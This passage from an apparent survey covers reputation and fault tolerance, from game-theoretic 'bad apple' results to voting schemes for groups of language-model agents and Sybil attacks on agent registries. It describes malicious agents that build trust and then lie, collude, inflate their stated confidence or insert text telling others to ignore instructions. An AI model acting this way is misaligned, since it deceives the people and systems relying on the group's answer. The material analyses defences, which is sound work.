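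A permanent defector starts a new infection right after every signal. If the signal came every 20 rounds in a population of 100, fewer than a third of the members would cooperate in an average round. More frequent signals would preserve more cooperation but would also shorten the punishment that deters everyone else.

*A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) studies populations in which each member has a small, independent chance of being a "bad apple" that always defects. It proves that as the population grows, cooperation all but disappears in every equilibrium of the anonymous game, so no cleverer plan can sustain it in a large population. This holds even if everyone can see everyone's actions.

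Perfect observation doesn't help because a strategic member can pretend to be one who never cooperates. The population could threaten to stop cooperating if it finds too many defectors, but one more defector rarely pushes the count over the limit. Suppose that working lowers a member's own payoff by 1 and raises the others' payoffs by 3 in total, split evenly among them, and that 1% of members never work. The rest are supposed to work in the first round. If more than k members shirk in that round, everyone stops working for good. Otherwise, those who worked keep working until one of them shirks, and then they all stop. The table gives the largest k for which very patient members would rather work than pretend to be members who never work.

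| Population | Expected number of bad apples | Largest workable k | Chance that work continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.09 | 0 | 91% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 68 | Below 0.1% |

In the small group, a member who shirks almost certainly ends the arrangement for everyone, including itself. In the largest group, each member's choice matters only if the limit is so strict that the members who never cooperate nearly always exceed it on their own.

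### When members can recognize one another

Most reputation systems identify their members, so anonymity is a strong assumption. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) drop it in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* and let members reward or punish specific others. They find that identification is enough to sustain cooperation in some games but not others, depending on whether the population can hold a defector's payoff below the average.

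An action is population dominant if anyone who takes it earns more than the population average, by at least a positive constant times the share of members who act differently. When the members who never cooperate ("bad apples") take such an action, they do better on average than the strategic members who cooperate. A strategic member can get nearly the same payoff by imitating them, and in a large population this hardly changes the number of apparent bad apples, so in equilibrium almost everyone imitates them.

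The table shows how this condition applies to Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples when the population is large and a few members always act selfishly.

| Situation | Can cooperation last? |
|---|---|
| Members meet in pairs and know their partner | Yes, members refuse to cooperate with known defectors |
| Members produce a shared benefit and can send one another money | No, someone who neither works nor pays stays above the average |
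| As above, but members can impose fines | Yes, fines can push a shirker below the average |
| One reliable payer with enough money rewards each worker | Yes |
| A large group of payers rewards workers, but each payer may be a type that never pays | No |

The second row is the most surprising, because members know exactly who worked and could pay only them. But payments between members don't make the group richer, and in the model each transfer loses 1%. A member that neither works nor pays still gets the shared benefit, so it stays ahead of the average however the others pay each other, and the group can deter shirking only by taking something from the shirker.

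Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse. Cooperation can last if actions are visible, members are patient, and the strategic members strictly prefer showing that they are strategic to imitating a bad apple. They show it in the first round by taking an action that a bad apple would never take. In the pairwise game, they then cooperate with one another and defect against anyone who did not take that action.

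An arbitrarily faulty member could pass the test and defect later. This does limited harm in the pairwise game, because each partner can stop cooperating with that member without punishing anyone else. The proof of the general result doesn't cover such members, since it assumes that anyone who passes the test is strategic. The result is also much weaker than t-immunity, which requires that faulty members hurt nobody.

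The negative result may say little about pools of ordinary size. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a chance z that each member is a bad apple, the average share of actions that differ from the bad apples' action is at most

(1 − z) × Δ × (1 + c)/c.

Δ measures how hard it is to notice one extra bad apple. If members' types are independent, it equals the probability of the most likely number of bad apples among the other members. With z = 1%, Δ is 0.92 in a population of nine and 0.13 in a population of a thousand. The formula implies cooperation below 10% only when the population exceeds about 14,000 if c is 0.5, or about 16 million if c is 0.01.

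One of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples also appears to be wrong. In it, members meet in pairs and know their partners. A member who cooperates loses C, gives the partner B, and gives every other member X. They conclude that cooperation fails in large populations when X exceeds (B − C)/2. Payoffs grow with the population because more members benefit from each act of cooperation, so the proof works only if Δ shrinks faster than the payoffs grow. They assert in a footnote that Δ shrinks exponentially. But the most likely of N possible numbers has a probability of at least 1/N, so Δ can't shrink faster than 1/N.

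The threat to stop all cooperation works well in this example, which has 1,000 members, 1% of them bad apples, with B = 2 and C = X = 1. If one more defector ends cooperation, every member loses about 980 per round, while the defector saves only 1 by defecting. Very patient members would therefore cooperate even if the limit were 20 defectors, and the bad apples would exceed that limit less than 1% of the time.

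The negative result also assumes that no pair of members has more closely related types than any other pair. If some members' types are strongly correlated, the population can check how related members behave to catch a strategic member that imitates a bad apple.

The master in the volunteer-computing mechanism resembles the reliable payer in the table. It pays for correct work from its own funds and can stop giving tasks to a worker, so the workers don't have to support cooperation among themselves. The agents in the fishing environment could remove an agent that overfished. Removal works like a fine because it takes away the agent's future catch and leaves more fish for the rest. When the neutral party in Ng and Shen's market carried out both sides of a trade, a permanent cheat could not cheat in that trade, regardless of what the other agents knew about the cheat.

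## Weighting answers by reputation in groups of language-model agents

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a rule then turns the results into a single answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, divide the process into three phases:

- *Propose.* Each agent answers alone.
- *Debate.* The agents exchange answers for one or more rounds and may revise them.
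- *Decide.* A rule combines the latest answers into one.

Systems that use reputation usually apply it in the last phase, weighting each agent's vote by its reputation score. They then pick the answer with the largest total weight, as the master does in volunteer computing. Other systems give every agent one vote, ask another model to judge the answers, or weight each vote by the agent's confidence.

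In volunteer computing, the master uses audits to learn which workers were right, but debates among language-model agents often have no audits. Zhang and colleagues point out that the only visible outcome is the group's answer, which does not show how well each agent did. Each agent's reputation score must then be based on another model's estimate of the quality of each answer, so that model's mistakes affect the score.

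### When three trusted agents turn

Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, both answers are equally common, and an agent is right with probability p, independently of the others. The best weight for its vote is then the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(p/(1 − p)). An agent that is right 99% of the time gets a weight of about 4.6, and one that is right 80% of the time gets about 1.39.

Suppose a pool has ten agents, three with a 99% record and seven with an 80% record. The three have a combined weight of 13.8 and the seven have 9.7, so the three win even if all seven disagree with them. If past records reliably predict current answers, the three should win, because the odds are about 59 to 1 that they are correct. But if the three behaved well only to build up their scores and then start lying, which is called on-off behaviour, they still outvote the other seven. It would take ten honest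 agents with 80% records to outvote them.

The table compares log-odds weights with equal votes, with ties broken at random.

| | Equal votes | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results while all ten are honest | 0.30% | 0.014% |
| Wrong results when the three lie together | 29% | 100% |

An honest group makes few errors with equal votes, and log-odds weights remove most of them. But as with the LINEAR score for audited workers, the three can keep their 99% records indefinitely if they lie together on only one task in a hundred. Log-odds voting then gets 1% of tasks wrong, compared with about 0.5% for equal votes. The formula assumes that the three make their mistakes independently, and a violation of that assumption cannot be detected from their individual records.

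### Checking the current answer as well as the record

MiniRep, which Zhang and colleagues developed at Tsinghua University, judges each answer before counting it. Their example is a problem that asks for the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. The right answer is (3, −1), but three agents with strong records submit (3, 1). If their records outweigh those of the other seven, a vote based on records alone picks the wrong centre. MiniRep takes these steps instead:

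1. It measures how much support each answer has from the other agents. Agents that run on the same underlying model form a clone group, and this step counts each group as one source.
2. A small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, estimates the probability that the answer is correct.
3. A small neural network looks for signs of an attack, such as text that tells others to ignore their instructions or falsely claims that everyone agrees.
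4. MiniRep blocks the most suspicious answers, up to 30% of them, and adjusts the weights of the rest.
5. It limits the weight of each clone group, selects seven of the ten agents, and takes a weighted vote.
6. After the vote, it updates the agents' records.

In step 4, MiniRep multiplies the weight from an agent's record by

exp(3(q − m) − 8r),

where q is the estimated quality of its answer, m is the median quality and r is the estimated risk. A blocked answer has an r of at least 0.9 and loses another 99% of its weight, which leaves it with almost nothing. Even without blocking, a modest difference in quality can be enough. In the log-odds example, the seven honest agents would win if the three liars' answers scored just 0.12 below the median on a scale from 0 to 1.

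MiniRep needs this correction because its record weights rise steeply with an agent's scores. Apart from small constants and penalties, they grow with the sixth power of the agent's average estimated correctness and the cube of its average quality. Without MiniRep's answer checks and limits on clone groups, three agents that score 10% higher than the other seven on both averages would outvote them.

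The limit counts m equally weighted clones as 1 + 0.15(√m − 1) agents, so three clones count as 1.11 agents and nine as 1.3. Applying it requires knowing which agents share a model. Zhang and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable where a registry lists each agent's model, but an open pool may have no reliable registry.

MiniRep restores an agent's influence fairly quickly. A flagged answer leaves an agent with almost no influence for the next three tasks. By the published formulas, the agent regains most of its weight within about ten tasks if its later answers look good. This suits an error-prone agent, but it also lets an on-off attacker try again about every ten tasks, so the check on the current answer has to catch the attacker each time.

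### How much of the gain comes from reputation

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks each from MATH (competition mathematics), GoEmotions (identifying the emotions a short text expresses), and HumanEval Pro (writing Python programs). They combined four mixes of stronger and weaker models, four choices of which agents were malicious, and seven attacks, for a total of 112 conditions per dataset.

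| Attack | What the malicious agents do |
|---|---|
| Random coordinated | Submit the same randomly chosen wrong answer |
| Optimized coordinated | Search for the wrong answer that should affect the result most |
| Diverse collusion | Support one wrong conclusion with different proposals |
| On-off | Behave honestly for 30 tasks, then attack on every task |
| Adaptive | Build a reputation in the same way, then attack with only some members at a time |
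| Arithmetic operator | Change one arithmetic operation in an honest answer |
| Boundary value | Change a limit or constant in an honest answer |

The next table compares MiniRep with the best of seven other methods, which is not always the same one.

| Score (%) | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
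| GoEmotions, all labels right | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| GoEmotions, partial credit | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |
| HumanEval Pro | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |

On MATH, MiniRep beat every other method in 84 of the 112 conditions. It won 55 of the 56 conditions in which all or most of the agents used strong models, but only 29 of the other 56.

MiniRep was already 7.5 points ahead on MATH when nobody attacked, so most of its lead does not come from resisting attacks. Attacks lowered its score by 4.8 points on average, compared with only 0.9 for Beta reputation, the best other method under attack. The lead likely comes from the small model that estimates correctness. MiniRep used these estimates before each vote, while the other methods that keep records received them only afterward. Zhang and colleagues compare complete systems, so their main results cannot show how well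 these estimates would work without reputation scores.

The programming results show that reputation adds little when answers can be checked well. Every method chose among the submitted programs mainly by whether they passed the examples in the task, and the agents' weights had much less influence. Of the eight programming conditions that Zhang and colleagues report with on-off and adaptive attacks, MiniRep won five, tied two and lost one. Its winning margins were one to three points, equivalent to one to three programs out of 100.

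Some features of the test favoured MiniRep. Its limit on blocked answers, three in ten, matched the number of malicious agents, and Zhang and colleagues had trained its detectors on five of the seven kinds of attack. The adaptive attack, however, used MiniRep's records to select the attackers, which made it hardest for MiniRep. The tests skipped the debate phase and gave all methods the same stored first answers, so the results don't show what happens when malicious agents can persuade honest ones.

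### Three older scores on the same answers

Three of the other methods adapt well-known reputation systems:

- *Beta reputation*, the system by Jøsang and Ismail, weights an agent by its average quality so far.
- *EigenTrust* comes from file-sharing networks, where users rate one another and a rating counts for more if the rater is itself trusted.
- *TrueSkill* comes from online games. It estimates each player's skill from a series of rankings and subtracts a margin for uncertainty.

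The agents in this test did not rate one another, so Zhang and colleagues gave every rater in EigenTrust the same ratings. The repeated calculation that distinguishes EigenTrust then has no effect. Each agent's weight is just its good results minus its bad ones, as a share of the total, mixed with a small equal weight for every agent. The test therefore provides little evidence about EigenTrust as its inventors meant it to be used.

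The methods that keep records also choose the seven highest-scoring agents before voting, which helps an on-off attacker. In the earlier example, the three turncoats have the best records, so all three stay in the group while three honest agents drop out. The table shows the turncoats' share of the vote, assuming the scores match the agents' true records. The last two columns give the measured accuracy on GoEmotions, averaged over all attacks.

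| Weights | Turncoats' share, all ten vote | Turncoats' share, top seven vote | GoEmotions, no attack | GoEmotions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30% | 43% | 18.50% | 10.71% |
| Beta | 35% | 48% | 21.50% | 19.59% |
| EigenTrust | 40% | 53% | 17.75% | 12.42% |
| TrueSkill | Over half if rated 3.5 points higher | Over half if rated 1.2 points higher | 20.50% | 17.79% |
| Log-odds | 59% | 71% | Not tested | Not tested |

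Equal votes did worst under attack, so records were useful even without a check on the current answer. This is expected if most attackers don't try to earn a good record first, since their scores fall and they drop out of the top seven. Beta's flat weights held up best among the three older systems. In the example, they leave the turncoats just short of a majority, but only if all four remaining honest agents answer correctly.

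### Voting by confidence

A group can also weight each agent's vote by how confident the agent is in its current answer. This requires no record of past behaviour, so an agent gains no influence from a long period of behaving well. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose one such method, CP-WBFT, in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They measure confidence in two ways. With the prompt-level probe, the agent states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. With the hidden-level probe, a classifier trained on right and wrong answers computes a confidence score from the model's internal activations as it answers.

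Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour has higher confidence. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and the number of supporters only breaks ties. Zheng and colleagues report that this works when six of the seven agents are Byzantine. With the hidden-level probe, the group's answer was right every time on grade-school mathematics and a test of safety judgements.

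The same rule lets one liar defeat six honest agents. If the six are right and report an average confidence of 0.95, a liar that reports 1.00 wins the vote. When every agent can see every other, the honest agents whose confidence is below 1.00 adopt the liar's answer before the vote. Lee and colleagues make this criticism of self-reported confidence. The hidden-level probe is harder to fool, but only if a trusted party runs the models or can read their activations directly, because an outside agent could send false activations as easily as a false confidence score.

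### Surviving six faulty agents in seven

Six in seven is far above the classical limit of fewer than a third. The two figures measure different things.

An agent can check the working behind a mathematical answer, whereas a general in the Byzantine generals problem can't tell from an order whether it is genuine. If honest agents could always tell right answers from wrong ones, they wouldn't need to vote, because one right answer would be enough, however many wrong ones came with it.

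The outcome then depends on how often the check errs. Suppose it always accepts the right answer but also accepts a wrong one 5% of the time. If six faulty agents send the same wrong answer, the check rejects it 95% of the time. If they send six different wrong answers and the check errs independently on each, it rejects all six only 74% of the time. An adversary that can test answers against the check in advance will get a wrong answer accepted even more often.

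The classical limit also covers any behavior by faulty members, while Zheng and colleagues tested particular kinds of faulty agent. In the mathematics test with the prompt-level probe, between 59% and 70% of the agents' first answers were correct. Even if the one honest agent was always right, the six "Byzantine" agents must have been right more than half the time. They behaved like error-prone agents, and an adversary would have been much harder to outvote.

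The hidden-level test was harder, since exactly one agent in seven started with the right answer. But each test used only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues selected because strong models answered them well and weak models did not. Ten right answers out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The perfect score also measures the final count over all the agents. In a star-shaped network with a faulty agent at the centre, only two of the seven agents reached the right answer themselves. Someone trustworthy therefore has to collect the answers and confidence scores and do the final count.

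Self-reported confidence did much worse on the safety questions. The group's answer was right 20% to 40% of the time, depending on the network, compared with 90% to 100% in mathematics. In three of the seven network layouts, fewer agents had the right answer after the exchange than before it. Far fewer agents started with the right answer than in mathematics, and their stated confidence was no guide to which agents they were.

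### Coordination without a leader

Some systems for language-model agents borrow more directly from Byzantine agreement and have a leader propose one answer for the others to vote on. In one such system, Trusted MultiLLMN, votes are weighted by reputation, and agents vote for the leader's answer if they consider it better than their own. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, object that a series of bad leaders can delay the group for many rounds, and that a mediocre proposal can win while better answers are never read.

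DecentLLMs has no leader. Worker agents answer in parallel, and a separate group of evaluator agents scores every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual and logical consistency. The system combines each answer's scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores, and selects the answer with the highest result. It does not weight agents by reputation, although it keeps records that could later help decide which agents belong in each group.

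Jo and Park's paper contains no theorems, but Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, incorrectly credits it with proving that stochastic agents, whose answers vary from run to run, need new verification methods. Jo and Park assume an honest majority among both workers and evaluators, and they take the geometric median's tolerance from earlier work. Chu also lists the paper twice in the references, with two different sets of authors.

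The paper reports a small set of experiments. On 100 multiple-choice problems, DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 and 50 for two leader-based rules. Jo and Park did not run the leader-based systems but assumed that the leader's answer would rank about a third or halfway down the list, so the size of the gap depends on that assumption. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision regardless of how many agents were faulty. The other designs took longer with each faulty leader, in a comparison that assumed the faulty agents would lead first.

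In another test, Jo and Park added colluding evaluators to eight honest ones. The colluders gave full marks to a Byzantine worker, which inserted advertisements and changed numbers, and zero to everyone else. The system still picked a right answer with six colluders, but with seven it picked the Byzantine worker's answer, even though the honest evaluators outnumbered the colluders eight to seven.

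This can happen despite the geometric median's known tolerance, which ensures only that a minority cannot move the median arbitrarily far. Scores already have to lie between 0 and 20, so even a limited shift can reverse a ranking. An ordinary median of the evaluators' total scores would have done better here. The honest evaluators gave the best answer at least 66 points out of 100 and the Byzantine answer at most 39. With seven colluders, the medians would have been 66 and 39, and a right answer would have won.

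The honest evaluators were not very reliable either. In the same example, a wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0 and a right one 55.6. Jo and Park acknowledge that large disagreements among honest evaluators make the system easier to manipulate. The Byzantine worker was easy to detect because its answers were obviously bad, and a plausible wrong answer would be a harder test.

### Scores that each agent keeps for itself

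MiniRep keeps one central record for each agent. In the networks that Buchegger and Le Boudec studied, each node instead keeps its own ratings of other nodes. Lee and colleagues apply this idea to single answers by having the receiving agent compute the confidence score, so a sender cannot raise its score just by claiming to be certain. A persuasive wrong answer may still get a high score, especially from a weak receiver.

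Local ratings don't require a trusted centre, but each agent has less evidence because it sees only its own neighbours' behaviour. A faulty agent can also keep the trust of part of the network by treating some neighbours well and others badly.

The fault limit is also local. Lee and colleagues use an "F-local" model, which limits each reliable agent to at most F faulty neighbours instead of limiting the total number of faults. Suppose 100 agents sit on a ten-by-ten grid that wraps around at the edges, so that each has four neighbours. A limit of F = 1 allows 20 faulty agents if they are spread out so that every reliable agent is next to exactly one. But just two faulty agents exceed the limit if they are next to the same reliable agent. A local limit is therefore most plausible when faults occur independently across the network, and least plausible when an adversary can choose where to place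 its agents.

### Tasks where nobody can recognize the right answer

Language-model agents lose their advantage over the classical generals when an answer gives no clue to whether it is right. The clearest case is a task with no right answer. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), agents with no reason to prefer any particular number repeatedly propose numbers and exchange messages until they settle on one. The experiments used two Qwen3 models in groups of 4, 8 and 16. A single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse.

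Even without any Byzantine agents, larger groups agreed more slowly and less often. Groups did better when their instructions did not mention that some members might be Byzantine, so a warning meant to protect the agents can make agreement harder. A record of who follows the procedure might help here, but a record of correct answers would not.

Other tasks have a right answer that is hard to check. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) consider agents that vote on changes to a computer system, such as giving an account permission to modify it. Even if every agent follows the voting procedure, the group may approve a change that breaks a security rule. He and Yu call such a mistake an epistemic fault and count it separately from Byzantine faults.

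Suppose that a change needs q approvals from N agents, of which f are Byzantine. Let e be the largest number of other agents that might approve the same bad change, and let u be the number that might fail to approve a good one. Three conditions then follow:

- A bad change cannot pass if q > f + e.
- A good change can still pass if q ≤ N − f − u.
- Two conflicting changes cannot both pass if 2q − N > f.

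With ten agents, two of them Byzantine, the last condition requires at least seven approvals. At seven, the group can withstand four honest agents that make the same mistake, but only one that wrongly rejects a good change or fails to answer in time. At eight, it can withstand five that make the same mistake, but a good change needs the approval of every honest agent. He and Yu treat e and u as limits that hold with a chosen probability. The designer has to estimate these limits from tests, and an average error rate is not enough to estimate e, which depends on how often the agents make the same mistake at the same time.

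## New identities, and many copies of one model

Every score described so far belongs to a name, so it works only while the member keeps that name. If members can create new names freely, a member can escape its score in two ways. It can drop a name with a bad record and return under a new one (whitewashing), or it can run many names at once and have them vouch for one another (a Sybil attack).

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who joined an online group for people with eating disorders and told false stories to win sympathy. When the group found out and banished her, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to a third group. After a similar hoax, a group for parents of premature babies began to check that its members were parents, and the suspicion put off some honest newcomers.

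### What honest newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick show that this drawback is hard to avoid. In their model, a fraction α of the players is permanently replaced by newcomers each round. Players meet in random pairs. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner gets −1. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but anyone can take a new name between rounds.

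If names were permanent, the players could keep everyone cooperating by threatening to refuse to cooperate for one round with anyone who had just broken the rules. When players can change names freely, one can defect, collect a payoff of 2 and return as an apparent newcomer, with whom the others will cooperate.

The remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who defects against it often enough that a player loses as much by starting again as it gains by defecting. With α = 0.1, so that players stay for ten rounds on average, the established player must defect with probability 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)), or 58%, in a large population with few mistakes. An honest newcomer then expects to lose 0.05 in its first round instead of gaining 1. It later recovers about half of this 1.05 difference by defecting against other newcomers, so its net loss is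 0.53, or 5% of what it would gain from ten rounds of cooperation.

A kinder rule would impose dues only in a round that follows a defection. If each player defects by mistake 1% of the time, a pool of ten gets through a round without a defection 90% of the time, so newcomers would seldom face dues. In a pool of a thousand, almost every round has a defection, so newcomers would almost always face them. Friedman and Resnick prove that in large populations with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than dues, and they say the same analysis applies to a few malicious players. Restarting under a new identity has to carry a penalty, and the penalty wastes least when an established player gains part of what the newcomer loses. Giving newcomers only low-stakes work at first wastes more.

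The scores for audited workers differ in whether they reward a worker for registering again under a new name. LINEAR and EXPONENTIAL give every newcomer a perfect score of 1, so a worker that fails an audit does better to register again. Under EXPONENTIAL, this also resets its count of caught errors. BOINC discourages new registrations because the worker must first pass ten audits again.

Under Friedman and Resnick's rule, an established player that defects by accident loses its standing and starts again as a newcomer, so an error-prone member faces the dues repeatedly. Dues don't deter an arbitrarily faulty member, but they give some protection against it. An established player that defects against a malicious newcomer gets 0, whereas one that cooperates would lose 1.

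### Charging for a name

An entry fee is the monetary equivalent. If the pool shares the fees among its members, nothing is wasted as long as the members are alike, but they usually aren't. Friedman and Resnick suppose that a rich player cares about money a hundredth as much as a poor one. With α = 0.1, the fee must be about 111 to stop a rich player from defecting and re-entering. Ten rounds of cooperation are worth only 10 to a poor player, so the poor player stays out.

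A stake is a deposit that honest members get back. The conditions given earlier set the size needed to deter cheating under one name, but if only part of the stake is slashed, changing names is cheap. A provider slashed from 125 to 100 can withdraw the 100, add 25 and register again with a clean record. The fix by Shang and colleagues, which audits suspicious providers more often, would then have no history to use. Their withdrawal delay helps only against a provider that cannot find another 125 in the meantime.

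Stakes work better against vote-stuffing if influence is proportional to the stake. Ten names with 13 each then carry the same weight as one name with 130. If nine honest members have staked 130 each, an adversary needs to stake 585 to hold a third of the total, however many names it uses. The adversary gets the money back if nobody catches it. The rule also gives rich members more influence, whether or not they are reliable.

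Friedman and Resnick prefer names that are free but cannot be replaced. A trusted intermediary issues each person one certificate per community and signs it without seeing the name on it, as one could sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other players treat anyone without a certificate as untrustworthy. The certificates limit each person to one name per community, but one person can run a thousand agents, so a pool of agents would have to count all of one owner's agents together.

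### EigenTrust and a ring of false raters

EigenTrust, the rating system from file-sharing networks, discounts praise from members that are not themselves trusted. Each member subtracts its bad dealings with another member from its good ones, and counts a negative result as zero. It then divides by the total, so that every member has exactly one unit of trust to give. Let cᵢⱼ be the share that member i gives to member j. The score of member j is

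tⱼ = (1 − a) × Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ + a × pⱼ.

The sum weights each rating by the rater's own score. The last term gives a fixed fraction a of all trust to "pre-trusted" members, which the designer chooses in advance, and pⱼ is member j's share of that fraction.

Take three members, A, B and C, and start with a = 0. A gives three-quarters of its trust to B and a quarter to C. B gives three-quarters to A and a quarter to C. C gives half to each. If everyone starts with a score of one-third, the first round of the calculation gives A and B 0.42 each and C 0.17. The second round gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, and the scores settle at 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20.

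Now C registers a second name, D, and the two give all their trust to each other. Every round, a quarter of the trust that A and B hold flows to C and D and none flows back, so A and B eventually have none left. Pre-trusted members limit the damage, as the table shows for a = 0.2 with A as the only pre-trusted member.

| | A | B | C, or C and D together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings, nobody pre-trusted | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
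| Ring, nobody pre-trusted | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Honest ratings, A pre-trusted | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Ring, A pre-trusted | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

Even in the last row, C alone has 0.28 of the trust and has overtaken B. If each honest member gives the ring a share x of its trust, the ring's total is (1 − a)x/(a + (1 − a)x), so adding more false names would not raise it. Raising a to 0.5 would cut the total to 0.20, but A would then hold more than half of all trust.

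The ring gets nothing if x is zero, so it needs good ratings from some honest members, and a period of good behaviour is enough to earn them. The arrangement also depends entirely on the pre-trusted members. If A is arbitrarily faulty and joins the ring, B's score falls to zero.

### Scores that false names cannot raise

In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) work out which scores resist attacks that use false names. They call a score symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the members are. EigenTrust without pre-trusted members is symmetric. They prove that no symmetric score resists these attacks, because an attacker can create enough false names to copy the whole network, including its ratings. The attacker then owns a copy of the best-rated member with the same score as the original.

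A safe score therefore has to start from somebody's point of view. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, likewise calls full personalization necessary. It isn't sufficient, because EigenTrust with a pre-trusted member still rewards the ring (last row of the table).

Cheng and Friedman find that some scores that pass trust along paths are safe. Suppose A trusts B up to 6 and C up to 2, and B trusts C up to 2. At most 4 units of trust can flow from A to C, 2 directly and 2 through B. C's claims about another member, D, don't change that limit. C might still climb the ranking by cutting its own links, which lowers the scores of members who depended on them. A score based on each member's best path prevents this, as long as trust never grows along a path. C can then lower only members whose best path runs through C, and those members already ranked no higher than C.

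D can also have a score of 4, so a user who judges the two names separately may still risk 8 in total. *AgentValve* (2026), a scheme for authorizing payments between AI agents, instead limits the total that honest agents extend to a whole region of the network, so adding names inside the region gains nothing. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) tolerates some false names but limits what they can earn.

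*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* covers mixed pools more directly. Its protocol limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do, regardless of how many users there are. Because the limit applies to each user separately, it seems an adversary could do more damage by creating more identities.

### An open registry of agents

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard that gives agents from different companies a public place to register names and collect ratings. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it. The number is a transferable token, so an owner can sell an agent together with its good record. A second registry holds ratings from clients, and a third is meant for independent checks of an agent's work.

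Under the 2025 draft, an agent that accepted a task authorized the client to rate it. A later text, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, requires a signed authorization and a score from 0 to 100, but states that Sybil attacks are "still possible". These attacks work because an agent can authorize its owner's other identities to rate it. The version in use has neither requirement. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that any address may rate any agent except one it owns or operates, and may enter almost any number.

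Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, when the third registry was not yet running.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
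| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, so one extreme rating can ruin any agent's record. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Capping each rating at 100 doesn't help much, because one more perfect rating would lift the typical agent's average above 90.

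The flagged shares are less certain than the other figures. Xiong and colleagues flag reviewers whose wallets got their first coins from the same source, directly or through a chain of wallets. They exclude funding by smart contracts, but customers of one exchange may also share a source without knowing each other. The largest groups do look automated, because they worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median Ethereum score by 11 points and lowered the median BNB score by 9.

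Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, capping the influence of each funding source, asking for proof of payment, and either making raters put up a stake or weighting them by the payments they have made. Proof of payment is the weakest of these on its own, because two names with one owner can pay each other and lose only the fees. Path-based scores would have few paths to use, because *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* finds that agents rarely rate one another and that the network of ratings is sparse.

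### Separate records, shared mistakes

A Sybil attack makes one member look like many. A clone group, whose agents all run copies of one model, has the same effect without anyone intending it. The agents may have different owners and separate records, but a question that misleads one will probably mislead the rest.

Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of benchmark tests. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among three wrong options would match a third of the time. The rate was only about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and more accurate models shared wrong answers more often. On questions about Colombian law, the rate of matching wrong answers was 87%, according to *Do Large Language Models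 Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one of 15 models had the right answer 98.4% of the time there, but their majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Confidence may not expose such errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and they were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

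*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures shared error on 568 forecasting questions. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation r, their average is as good as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. The three models are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that above 1.3. For people with a correlation of 0.2, the limit is 5. GPT-4o is an old model, but the HELM result gives no reason to think that better models share fewer errors.

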